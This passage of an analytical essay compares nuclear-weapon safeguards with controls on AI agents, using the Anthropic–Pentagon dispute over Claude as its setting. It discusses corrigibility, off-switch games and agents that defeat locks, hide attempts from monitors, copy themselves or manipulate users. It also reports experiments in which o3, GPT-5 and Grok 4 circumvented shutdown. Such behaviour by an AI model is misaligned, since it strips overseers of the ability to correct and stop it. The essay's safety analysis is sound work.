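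On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can use the 2018 law to exclude Claude from its own contracts and from the work its contractors do for it. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the broader boycott. Neither court required the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic.

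### A public commission and a private company

The generals of 1948 and the Pentagon of 2026 both objected to depending on outsiders for something they might need in a war. But the AEC was a public body, and the president appointed its leaders. If Truman had ordered it to hand over the bombs, the commissioners would have had no lawful reason to refuse. Anthropic is a private company and can turn down the government's business, at least until the government tries to compel it.

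The AEC and Anthropic also differed in what they still held. The AEC had the bombs, so a general who wanted one without the president's approval had to get past another organisation. Anthropic had already handed Claude over, and its remaining power lay in the training it had done and its ability to withhold the next model. A deployed model falls behind as rivals improve, though it does not decay as tritium does, so a military that relies on having the best model will soon need its supplier again.

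Civilian custody of warheads protected the president's authority against the military, whereas Anthropic's exclusions restricted what the president and the military could do together. The nuclear model has no equivalent to those exclusions. Under that model, a lawful surveillance programme that works as planned with the president's approval does not violate the "never" requirement, however objectionable it is.

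A single company's refusal is also a weak way to prevent such a programme. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns. If five companies can each provide an adequate model, the Pentagon needs only one of them to agree. Congress could pass a law that would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used. Anthropic's best answer is that Congress has not yet done so, and that until it does, a company should not have to sell a product for a use it thinks is wrong.

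### Which restriction resembles a PAL

A supplier can restrict a model through a contract, training or a remote switch. These work very differently, although people on both sides of the dispute sometimes discussed them together.

| Restriction | Where it is | What it responds to | Who can lift it | Present in Claude on Pentagon systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, for comparison | Inside the weapon | A code | Whoever has the code | – |
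| Contract term | In a legal agreement | Nothing; it relies on people obeying | The two parties, by agreement | Yes, the two exclusions |
| Trained refusal | In the model's weights | The content of a request | The supplier, by training another model | Yes, to some extent |
| Remote switch | In a link between supplier and model | The supplier's decision | The supplier | No, on the evidence before Lin |

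A contract term is the form of control least like a PAL, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. It resembles America's legal custody of the bombs on allied runways around 1960, which little except a sentry enforced. The Pentagon could have broken its contract with Anthropic, and the model would have run as before.

A remote switch would be the closest equivalent to the codes for nuclear weapons, because someone far away could decide whether the system worked. But the government holds the nuclear codes, and nobody proposed giving them to the companies that make the parts. A switch under Anthropic's control would have given a private company the kind of veto that Hegseth complained about, and it would have been a good reason to exclude Claude from any important operation.

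Like a PAL, a trained refusal is inside the system, so it goes wherever a copy goes and needs no connection to the supplier. But a PAL checks only a code, while a trained refusal responds to the purpose of the order and usually has no code that would unlock it, so a general with every proper authorisation may get the same refusal as a thief.

A true counterpart to a PAL would be a refusal that the Pentagon could turn off with its own credential. Claude might, for example, decline to analyse a dangerous virus until an authorised government laboratory proved its identity. That would have helped the CDC, and it would still stop a thief who had the model but not the credential. But it would not enforce Anthropic's two exclusions against the Pentagon, because the Pentagon would hold the credential.

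## What a weapon lock assumes and where self-directed systems differ

A coded lock suits an object that someone commands. American national security specialists disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be one. Some describe it as a weapon for a state to use, some describe it as an actor with its own aims, and several say it could be both.

In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND warned a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not hit back in kind. His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), also warned that AGI might become an "artificial entity" that escapes onto the internet, acts independently and has reasons to resist shutdown. The other three problems are a shift in the balance of power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous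 weapons, and an unstable race between countries. These three could arise even if every system obeyed its owner. RAND has also run exercises on the artificial entity problem, which *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues) calls the "robot insurgency" scenario.

In practice, it is hard to separate the picture of AI as a weapon its owner controls from the picture of AI as a system that acts on its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state that built and controlled a superintelligence could dominate its rivals, while a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project in either case. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton was willing to accept a 3 in a million chance that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that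 leaders in an AI race might accept a risk of 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times higher.

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a related argument in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security. He wrote that "superiority is not synonymous with security", because a powerful arsenal may deter enemies but doesn't prevent accidents. He used the protections around nuclear weapons as his model. But in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), he said that nuclear weapons had been easy to control compared with AI, since they can't think, copy themselves or rewrite the code that controls them. He also thought ordinary error was far more likely than a hostile machine.

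A general with a self-directed system needs to stop other people from using it, as he would with a weapon, but he also needs to know what the system will do with the access he has given it.

### What has to be true for a lock to work

Permissive action links (PALs) work well on warheads partly because of facts about warheads that engineers seldom need to mention:

- A warhead does nothing between orders.
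- The forbidden act is a single event, and it has to pass through one channel.
- Nothing inside the warhead is searching for the signal that unlocks it.
- A warhead cannot copy or change itself.
- The order fully specifies the act.

An AI agent may break all five, although its designers can restore some of them.

A warhead can sit in a bunker for 30 years and should do nothing on almost all of those days. An agent does most of its work after an authorized person has started it, so a lock that controls who can start it is already open by the time anything goes wrong. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm. Even if someone must enter a code each morning to start the agent, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 10% on the first day and 95% over 30 days.

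Designers can make an agent more like a warhead in this respect. Weights on a disk are as inert as a bomb, and a model that only answers questions stops after each answer. A developer can also set an agent's permissions to expire, so that it has to wait for a person to renew them. If the agent in the example worked for only one hour a day, at the same pace, its daily risk would fall to about 0.4%.

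Shutting an agent down does more harm once people depend on it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies that refuse to let AI make decisions could fall behind those that allow it. Business would then speed up until only AI could keep up, and people would lose the skills they need to take over again. They could still switch the AI off, but they would lose their livelihoods if they did.

### Locking what the agent acts through

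A nuclear explosion needs electricity to reach the detonators, and engineers know every gateway it can legitimately use. An agent's harmful acts have no such common path. The agent might do harm by sending an email, making a payment or changing a line of code, and each of these can be harmless or disastrous depending on the setting. An agent with ten tools can also combine two or more of them in 1,013 ways, even ignoring the order, so checking each tool separately leaves those combinations unexamined.

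The best reply is to lock the missile, bank account or network that the agent acts through, rather than the agent itself. A missile with a PAL needs the right code no matter who or what tries to launch it, so it would stay in its silo even if the agent were badly misaligned. This is a strong argument for those who see the nuclear model as a working template, because it uses the lock exactly as its inventors intended. They could secure the bomb without first understanding everyone who might want to steal it.

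Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, apply the same reasoning to AI in general. They think nobody yet understands well enough how a model's abilities and inclinations lead to a loss of control, so they focus on where and why people use the model, which resources and opportunities it has (its "affordances"), and what it has permission to do with them. Before giving an agent a tool, a team should ask whether the task requires it, consider every action the tool makes possible, and grant the fewest permissions needed. An agent that checks a company's accounts needs to read bank records but not make payments. If the bank rejects all payments from the agent's login, the money is fairly safe whatever the agent is trying to do.

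A lock works best when the dangerous things are few, easy to recognise and rarely needed. Nuclear missiles meet all three conditions. Machines that make DNA to order nearly meet them, and the companies that run them can refuse orders for known pathogens. Email and ordinary computers don't meet the conditions. An agent that defends a network may have to disconnect parts of it within seconds, and if it must wait for a human code it will fail at its job, which is a failure on the "always" side of the dilemma.

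Owners can also lock only what they own. The Pentagon could put a lock on every warhead because it had all the warheads, but an agent with internet access can reach millions of computers belonging to other people. Some of the software that runs power and water systems goes years without security updates, as Hendrycks and colleagues note.

The people who decide what an agent may do can make bad decisions. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more permissions. Even with a perfect lock on a missile, the president depends on reports that software may have helped to write. Danzig observed that nobody uses a nuclear weapon to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but commanders do use computers to make that decision. NTI (2025) reports a similar concern among its science advisers that a human in the loop might be necessary but not sufficient.

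### When something inside is looking for the key

Designers of permissive action links (PALs) planned for a clever thief, but they could assume that the warhead itself would play no part in defeating the lock. The strong links that guard against accidental detonation face an easier problem, because a broken wire does not search for the signal pattern that would close them. A self-directed AI system is different because, if a lock stands between the system and its goal, getting past the lock becomes a step toward that goal.

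Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. An AI planning to betray its makers would then have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong thought a superintelligent AI would find this only slightly harder than misbehaving without the detonator.

An agent that can keep trying is much more likely to get through a lock. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an agent that makes 10,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. If the lock shuts permanently after five failures, the chance is only 0.05%. Good cryptography makes repeated guessing impractical however intelligent the agent is, because trying every 128-bit key at a billion guesses a second would take about 10²² years.

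A capable agent would therefore look for a flaw in the software around the key. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI programs could search for such flaws tirelessly and adapt to the defences they met. Monitoring might catch such an attempt, unless the agent hid it. Finding no attempts in trials is weak reassurance if the model could tell it was being tested.

Keeping the code off computers is a partial answer. Software cannot read a slip of paper in a safe, but a person must take the paper out when a valid order arrives, and an agent may be able to deceive that person.

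### Copies, changes and loose orders

A weapon lock assumes the warhead is in one place, but a model is a file that can be copied, and stopping one copy does not stop the others. If a shutdown command independently has a 99% chance of reaching each of 100 copies, the chance of stopping them all is about 37%. The locks on the owner's accounts and networks also don't restrict a copy running on a stranger's computer.

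This objection also has good replies. A large model needs many advanced chips to run well, and locks on chips could make suitable hardware harder for a copy to find. An exact copy also keeps whatever restrictions training gave the original. Danzig suggested built-in expiry dates like the one in Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities and shut itself down after a set time.

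Expiry dates and trained restrictions protect less well against change. Most deployed models do not alter their own weights, but they can write programs and give instructions to other agents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a more extreme case in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed, design the next generation of AI. Tests of the first generation would provide little evidence of how the fifth would behave.

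The remaining difference is that an agent chooses most of the means of carrying out an order, which can cause trouble even with very simple software. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One of its solutions used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers, which met the stated goal but wasn't what the researchers had meant.

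One remedy is to name the forbidden means in the instructions. This is sensible when people can foresee those means, but nobody writing instructions for an oscillator would have thought to prohibit radios. Another remedy is to build a system that lets people correct it when they discover what they left out.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Soares and colleagues set four conditions. The system must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive the programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems.

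A weapon lock restrains a system from outside, whereas corrigibility concerns what the system would do if it had the chance to resist control. Soares and his co-authors did not want to build a machine that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a machine smarter than its makers might find a way. They were equally wary of adding penalties for deception, which they compared to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. A system that still gains from misleading people would look for ways to do it that the penalty did not cover.

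Researchers have studied shutdown as a small test case. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its work and *c* points for shutting down when its programmers press a button. There is a 50% chance that they will press it. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by deceiving them, but doing so lowers the value of its finished work to 9 points.

- If it behaves honestly, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × *c*, or 5 + 0.5*c*.
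- If it deceives them, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × *c*, or 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

The agent gains from deception whenever *c* is below 7.75. When *c* is above 10.25, it gains instead from raising the chance of a press to 90%, if it can do so with the same effort. It might even cause harm on purpose to make the programmers press the button.

Between those figures the agent leaves the button alone, but the safe range shrinks as manipulation gets easier. If manipulation takes no effort, only a reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, and that figure becomes wrong as soon as the agent finds work worth 20. A designer can keep adjusting the reward to match the value of carrying on, so that the agent is always indifferent to the button. It then has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one. In 2015 Soares and his colleagues knew of no design that met all their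 requirements.

A corrigible system would still need codes. A system that readily accepts correction from its programmers is dangerous if a thief can pose as one, and an enemy who can press the shutdown button can disable an air defence system. PALs and authentication codes are good at controlling who may give corrections.

### The off-switch game

Soares and colleagues doubted that making a machine uncertain about its goals would be enough to make it corrigible. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that under some conditions this uncertainty gives a machine a good reason not to disable its off switch.

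In the off-switch game, a robot considering an action can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose it and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't certain what that is. The human knows the value of the action but can't simply write it down. If the human switches the robot off, the robot therefore learns that the action was probably bad.

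Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the judge allows the good action and blocks the bad one.

The robot does best by waiting, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good.

Real judges make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error. If the judge is wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 20, which simplifies to 8 − 12*e*.

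| Judge's error rate | Value of waiting | Robot's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | Wait |
| 10% | 6.8 | Wait |
| 25% | 5 | Wait |
| 33.3% | 4 | Wait or act |
| 50% | 2 | Act without asking |

The robot does better by ignoring the judge if the judge is wrong more than one third of the time. If asking also loses the robot 1 point through delay, the limit falls to one quarter.

The kind of mistake the human makes also matters. If the human approves every action, good or bad, the robot gets 4 points, the same as if it acted alone. The robot therefore has no reason to bypass this human, and the designer can't tell from its obedience whether the human is any use as a safeguard.

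Confidence makes the robot harder to correct. If it is 99% sure that an action is good, it stops waiting for the judge once the judge's error rate exceeds about 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car carrying a toddler, where this may be right because the toddler should not be able to switch the car off. But it is dangerous when the robot is confident and wrong. They also found that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, particularly when it has many actions to choose from.

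The game assumes that the robot is trying to help, whereas a PAL works without any assumption about the warhead's intentions. A human's objection gives no useful information to a robot that cares only about making paperclips. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that even a robot with good intentions might disable its switch, learn what the human wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

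The later paper *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to separate shutting down from being helpful. It adds a shutdown instruction to a similar game and treats that instruction as an emergency stop, whose importance should not depend on the current task.

### Thornley's theorems and a proposed remedy

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examines how far that problem depends on an agent's particular goals. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Saying that an agent "prefers" an outcome means only that it acts as if it does.

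He proved three theorems, each under fairly ordinary conditions. Roughly, the first is that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to cause the press. The second is that agents that can tell better outcomes from worse ones finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third is that patient agents will accept a loss now to influence the button later, and more patient agents will accept a larger one.

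Suppose an agent would lose 100 points if it were shut down in ten days. If it values each day's points at 99% of the previous day's, it would give up as many as 90 points now to avoid the shutdown. An agent that values each day's points at half the previous day's would give up only about 0.1. The second agent is much easier to turn off, but it would be a poor choice to manage a year-long project.

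The theorems also suggest where to look for a solution, because a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. Such an agent might prefer earning £200 in a week to earning £100 in a week, but have no preference between either of those and anything that takes two weeks. It would then have no reason to give anything up to run for longer. Thornley argues that this would hold even for an agent that wanted only paperclips, and that a simple rule about length should be easier to train than all of human values. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case developers fail to make agents that always do what people want or that reliably avoid resisting shutdown.

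Early tests trained small agents this way to collect coins on a grid, where they could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose the short and long games about equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this wastes good opportunities. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that picks each half the time averages about 50, while an ordinary agent gets 100. A military drone trained this way would have a similar problem, since it would make no effort to avoid enemy fire if being shot down counts as shutdown.

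*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting itself down. If it escaped its restrictions, it would turn itself off instead of doing harm, much as a weak link disables a warhead in a fire. The main worry is that the AI might threaten people to make them press its shutdown button, a problem Soares and his colleagues raised about excessive shutdown rewards.

### Degrees of lost control

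"Loss of control" can mean anything from a deleted folder to human extinction. Stix and colleagues compared 12 scenarios from other writers by how much damage they would do and how hard it would be to stop. They divide them into three classes:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. An agent might erase a company's files, which staff then restore from backups.
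- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult, and perhaps very costly, to contain. A self-copying agent that disrupted a country's hospitals for weeks could be an example.
- *Strict loss of control* is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The classes help show what a safeguard is for. Limited permissions and good backups may be enough for a deviation, but a safeguard against strict loss of control has to work before the event, since nobody will be around to improve it afterwards. The scale is rough because it uses economic damage as a proxy for both severity and persistence. It also leaves out the gradual dependence that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe, in which people give up control through a long series of reasonable decisions.

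Stix and her colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or a malfunction, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They consider it very likely that society will eventually face such a threat.

That conclusion depends on how quickly safeguards improve. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. The nuclear record gives some support to both views, because engineers made accidental explosions much less likely but took decades to fit the improvements to the whole stockpile.

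### The sceptics' case

Some experts doubt that AI systems will resist control in any important way. CNAS (2019) wrote that there was "no need to fear a robot uprising" and that the real threat would come from people who rushed to deploy unsafe systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders will always be the ones who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. At the other extreme, Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage AGI at all.

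Thorstad, who makes the most detailed sceptical argument, questions whether systems are likely to resist shutdown when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. He does not deny that some systems will resist in some situations. Staying switched on helps with many goals, but a catastrophe would ruin many goals too. An agent that cares even moderately about human welfare may have good reason to stop when people urgently ask it to.

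Thorstad thinks Thornley's first theorem leaves out the effect of asking an agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it on command. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep working but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that something is wrong, much as in the off-switch game. Thornley would answer that developers may fail to train agents to care about such requests. Thorstad replies that failing to do everything people want is very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster.

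The experiments are consistent with both sides' views. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Thorstad reports that three of them, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, o3's rate fell to 2% and GPT-5's to zero, but Grok 4's was still 72%. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

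Thorstad reasonably concludes that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. Nothing in the task was dangerous, and the models are now old. But a command system could not rely on a shutdown that fails 2% of the time.

The two sides disagree partly about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants evidence of danger before people accept large claims about existential risk or give up performance for safety. The experts who reviewed American nuclear weapons in 1990 wanted a disputed design to be shown safe before anyone relied on it. Their standard makes sense for a system that can fire missiles, but applying it to every AI office assistant would rule out most useful software.

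In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) asked members of Congress and security experts what "no-regrets" steps the government could take against misuse and loss of control. A lock on the missile is an obvious candidate because it barely interferes with an agent's ordinary work. Thorstad and Thornley disagree about whether agents will resist control, but the lock is worth having whichever of them is right. Restricting an agent's email or its ability to run programs interferes with its work much more, so how much restriction is worthwhile depends partly on who is right.

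## Treating an AI agent as personnel

The people who hold a missile's codes, repair it or guard it have their own aims and judgement, and their jobs give some of them enough access to do great harm. A lock on the missile does not restrain them, so the armed forces vet them, watch them and never leave one of them alone with a weapon. An AI agent also has access and chooses how to use it, so rules written for people may suit it better than a lock does.

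### The Personnel Reliability Program

The United States set up the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) in the early 1960s to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last changed in 2022. The program requires certification for "critical" positions, such as bomber pilot, which combine access to weapons or codes with technical knowledge, and for "controlled" positions, such as crane operator, which give access without that knowledge. Cooks and clerks on the same base do not need certification.

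Before a candidate starts work, a certifying official checks their security investigation, reads their personnel file and interviews them. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, and the candidate takes drug tests. The official then makes an "overall common sense judgment" about whether the candidate has qualities such as emotional stability, integrity and a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty.

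Certifying officials must keep observing the people they have approved and can look at their medical, police and credit records. Investigators repeat the security check every five years. Everyone in the programme must report anything that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's.

An official who has doubts about someone can suspend them for up to three months, and extend the suspension to a year, without starting permanent removal. Permanent removal, called decertification, needs a second official's approval, but the first official's loss of confidence is a sufficient reason, without proof of misconduct. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, says that removal is not a punishment and is separate from any disciplinary action. This makes it easier for officials to act on a weak suspicion.

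### What the programme catches and misses

The Pentagon decertified 4.3% of the people in the programme in 1975 (5,128 of 119,625) and 2.9% in 1990 (1,900 of 66,510). *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) attributes most of the fall to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that the armed forces introduced in 1981. Drug abuse was still the most common reason for removal over the whole period, accounting for 30% of cases.

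These rates are hard to interpret because they count only the people whom officials found. The 1990 figure does not support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were serving in the nuclear forces at any one time. If officials took six months on average to notice a problem, about 950 of the people they later removed would have been serving on a given day, along with an unknown number whom they never noticed. Some of the 1,900 may also have had only a poor attitude to the job.

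Between January 1989 and January 1990, a Marine guarding weapons at the Bangor submarine base in Washington state shot himself in a guard tower, and three other men who had served there killed seven people. All four had been certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). One of the killers worked on the controls of a submarine's nuclear missiles. His peers knew that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and said he had no problem with killing, but the officials responsible for certifying him never learned this. A Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from colleagues.

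None of these deaths involved a nuclear weapon, but they show that a determined or disturbed person can pass the screening and keep the job. The armed forces therefore need a safeguard that still works when screening fails.

The programme can also give way to the "always" demand. Abrams reports that by 1991 the rules described it as a peacetime programme whose procedures might be impractical in war. Unscreened people could then handle weapons at the most dangerous time.

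### Two people at every weapon

The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone where they could tamper with a nuclear weapon. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) calls such places "no-lone zones". Both members of a team must be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), know the safety requirements of the task and be able to quickly notice if the other does something wrong. If someone is alone long enough to tamper with a weapon, the unit must report a violation even if the person touched nothing.

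Other rules make it less likely that both people will fail. Two people with only interim certification, whose background investigations are unfinished, may not form a team. A guard who controls the entrance may not serve as the second person for someone inside. The people who store tamper-detecting seals may not install them.

The rule is best known from missile launch centres, where two officers must turn their keys together. *Countdown to Doomsday*, the National Park Service's account of a Minuteman crew's work, explains that this counts as only one vote. A launch needs a second vote from another crew, as the U.S. Air Force's *The myth of the big red button* also explains. That vote could come from an airborne command post, so losing the other launch centres would not necessarily block a valid order.

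### Six warheads to Louisiana

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bound for Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Staff should have removed the nuclear warheads from all 12. Six still had them, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half.

The missiles hung from two racks of six. Staff at Minot had substituted one rack for another in the movement plan, but not in the documents crews used for daily work. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), the crew that opened the storage building did not properly check the missiles, and three other groups then failed to make required checks. The bomber's radar navigator looked at only one rack, which happened to be the one without nuclear warheads. A crew at Barksdale finally followed the procedure and found the warheads.

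If each of the four checks had independently missed a warhead 1 time in 100, all four would have missed it 1 time in 100 million. But the crews believed the missiles carried no warheads, and the board mentions this belief as a possible reason for the skipped checks. One mistaken belief could therefore have defeated all four checks, which would make the incident a common-cause failure.

Shortcuts had also become normal. Crews had once used placards and orange cones to mark racks without warheads, but by 2007 crews at Minot used a sheet of paper. Tow crews connected their vehicles before the first inspection was finished. Some airmen did not think an instruction to "verify" the payload meant they had to look at it.

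The board concluded that the problems had built up over more than a decade. It found other crews who were as confused about the rules as the airmen involved, and years of inspections had missed the changes. This makes its conclusion more convincing than General Richard Newton's statement at the Department of Defense's *DoD Press Briefing with Maj. Gen. Newton from the Pentagon, Arlington, Va* (2007) that the event was an isolated incident involving a limited number of airmen. Vetting for loyalty and stability would not have helped much, because the airmen were careless and nobody suggested they were disloyal.

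### Two copies of one model

Suppose two people check each action, and each fails to stop 1 in 1,000 wrongful actions. If their failures are independent, both will fail on 1 in a million. If two copies of one AI model with the same failure rate replace them, and a flaw in the model causes the failures, both copies will fail on the same cases. The joint failure rate is then still 1 in 1,000, so the second copy adds no protection.

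Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. If each checker fails with probability *p*, and a share *s* of those failures has a cause that defeats both, the joint rate is about *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)². With *p* at 1 in 1,000, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both checkers fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
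| 50% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

Even when only a tenth of failures share a cause, the pair is about a hundred times worse than two independent checkers.

Developers can estimate how much two checkers' failures overlap by giving both the same 100,000 test cases. If each fails on about 100 of them, independent checkers would probably never fail on the same case, but a pair that shares a tenth of its failures would do so about ten times. The test only reveals shared causes of failure that its cases include.

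Using copies of the same model could also make conspiracy easier. An officer who wants to misuse a weapon has to recruit a partner, who may report the attempt. Two copies that share an unintended aim might cooperate without communicating.

*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), by an Army War College professor and an Army officer, proposes something like a two-person rule for AI advice. A recommendation would reach a commander only if several independently developed models agreed on it. If the models disagreed, a human would investigate. The paper borrows the idea from artillery, where crews fire only after separate calculations of the aim match.

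Comparing models from rival companies is much better than asking one model twice, and disagreement between them is a useful warning. But their agreement is reassuring only if they make different mistakes, and they may make the same ones because they learn by similar methods from much of the same public text. Hill and Blair give no figures for how often such models are wrong together. Their method also works worst for the plans that interest them most, brilliant ones that look like mistakes. If only one model in five finds such a plan, the others will disagree, and a human who cannot follow the reasoning will have to decide.

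Pairing a person with a model is another way to avoid shared flaws. But under the Air Force's standard, the person must be able to spot the agent's wrongful act promptly, so an official who approves whatever appears on the screen does not count as a second person.

### The agent as an insider

Security officers use the term "insider threat" for someone who may misuse legitimate access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that government agencies should treat AI models in high-stakes work as insider threats, because a misaligned model could use its authorised access to damage national security. Apollo Research's online version of the memo adds that AI models now run on classified networks and that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform has had more than 1.3 million users.

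*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also applies personnel security to AI. It separates what an organisation does before trusting someone, such as vetting, from what it does afterwards, such as monitoring.

Testing a model before deployment corresponds to vetting a recruit, and a widely used model has a longer record than any recruit. A PRP official looks for debts, divided loyalties and secrets that a blackmailer could exploit, but Lawfare notes that AI models do not betray people for money, ideology, coercion or ego. Testers have to look for other weaknesses, such as unintended aims learned in training or a tendency to obey instructions an outsider has hidden in a document.

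Vetting also has different consequences when the staff are copies of one model. Suppose 3% of certified officers are unreliable. A force of 1,000 would have about 30 of them, and 970 colleagues who might notice. If a model has a 3% chance of a serious hidden flaw, either all 1,000 copies have it or none do. The expected number of flawed staff is 30 in both cases, but if the model is flawed, there is no unflawed copy to report the problem.

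Personnel training has a strong counterpart in AI, since developers can change a model's weights directly and repeat a lesson millions of times. They still have to check whether the lesson carries over to a new job. Under the PRP, a certified person who transfers to another nuclear post needs an interview with the new certifying official. An agency could likewise retest an AI agent whenever the agent gets a new task, tool or model version.

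Of the Pentagon's controls on nuclear personnel, limited access applies best to AI agents. The Pentagon keeps certified positions to the minimum that the mission needs and reviews the list every year. An agency could limit and review agents' permissions in the same way. It could also adopt the Pentagon's distinction between critical and controlled positions, since an agent that reads missile maintenance reports needs less scrutiny than one that can alter the maintenance software.

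An agency can supervise an AI agent more closely than it can supervise a person, because it can record everything the agent does and need not worry about the agent's privacy. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call for a continuous record of each system's decisions, and for warnings that reach a person in time to intervene. Keeping that person attentive is the hard part. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, reports the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching a system that rarely fails. The airmen at Minot seem to have relaxed in much the same way.

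Removing an AI model on suspicion alone is easier to justify than removing a person, because no career is at stake, but it can do more harm to readiness. The Personnel Reliability Program removed 1,900 people in 1990 and kept 97% of its staff, whereas an agency that loses confidence in a model has to suspend every copy. The agency can safely act on suspicion only if it has a different model, or enough trained people, ready to take over. The Pentagon allowed up to six months to replace Claude.

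Pfaff questions the comparison with personnel. He thinks commanders should judge how well people, models, data and procedures work together, as they would judge a combat unit, rather than treat a model as a staff officer whose estimates are either right or wrong. That is good advice for a headquarters, where a sound model can still mislead an overworked staff. But someone still has to decide whether to give a particular model access to a particular network, and the PRP is a better guide to that decision.

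### Mission command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what an operation is meant to achieve and leaves them to choose the means. This lets a unit keep fighting when it loses contact with headquarters, which helps meet the "always" demand. Anyone who gives an AI agent a goal is using something similar.

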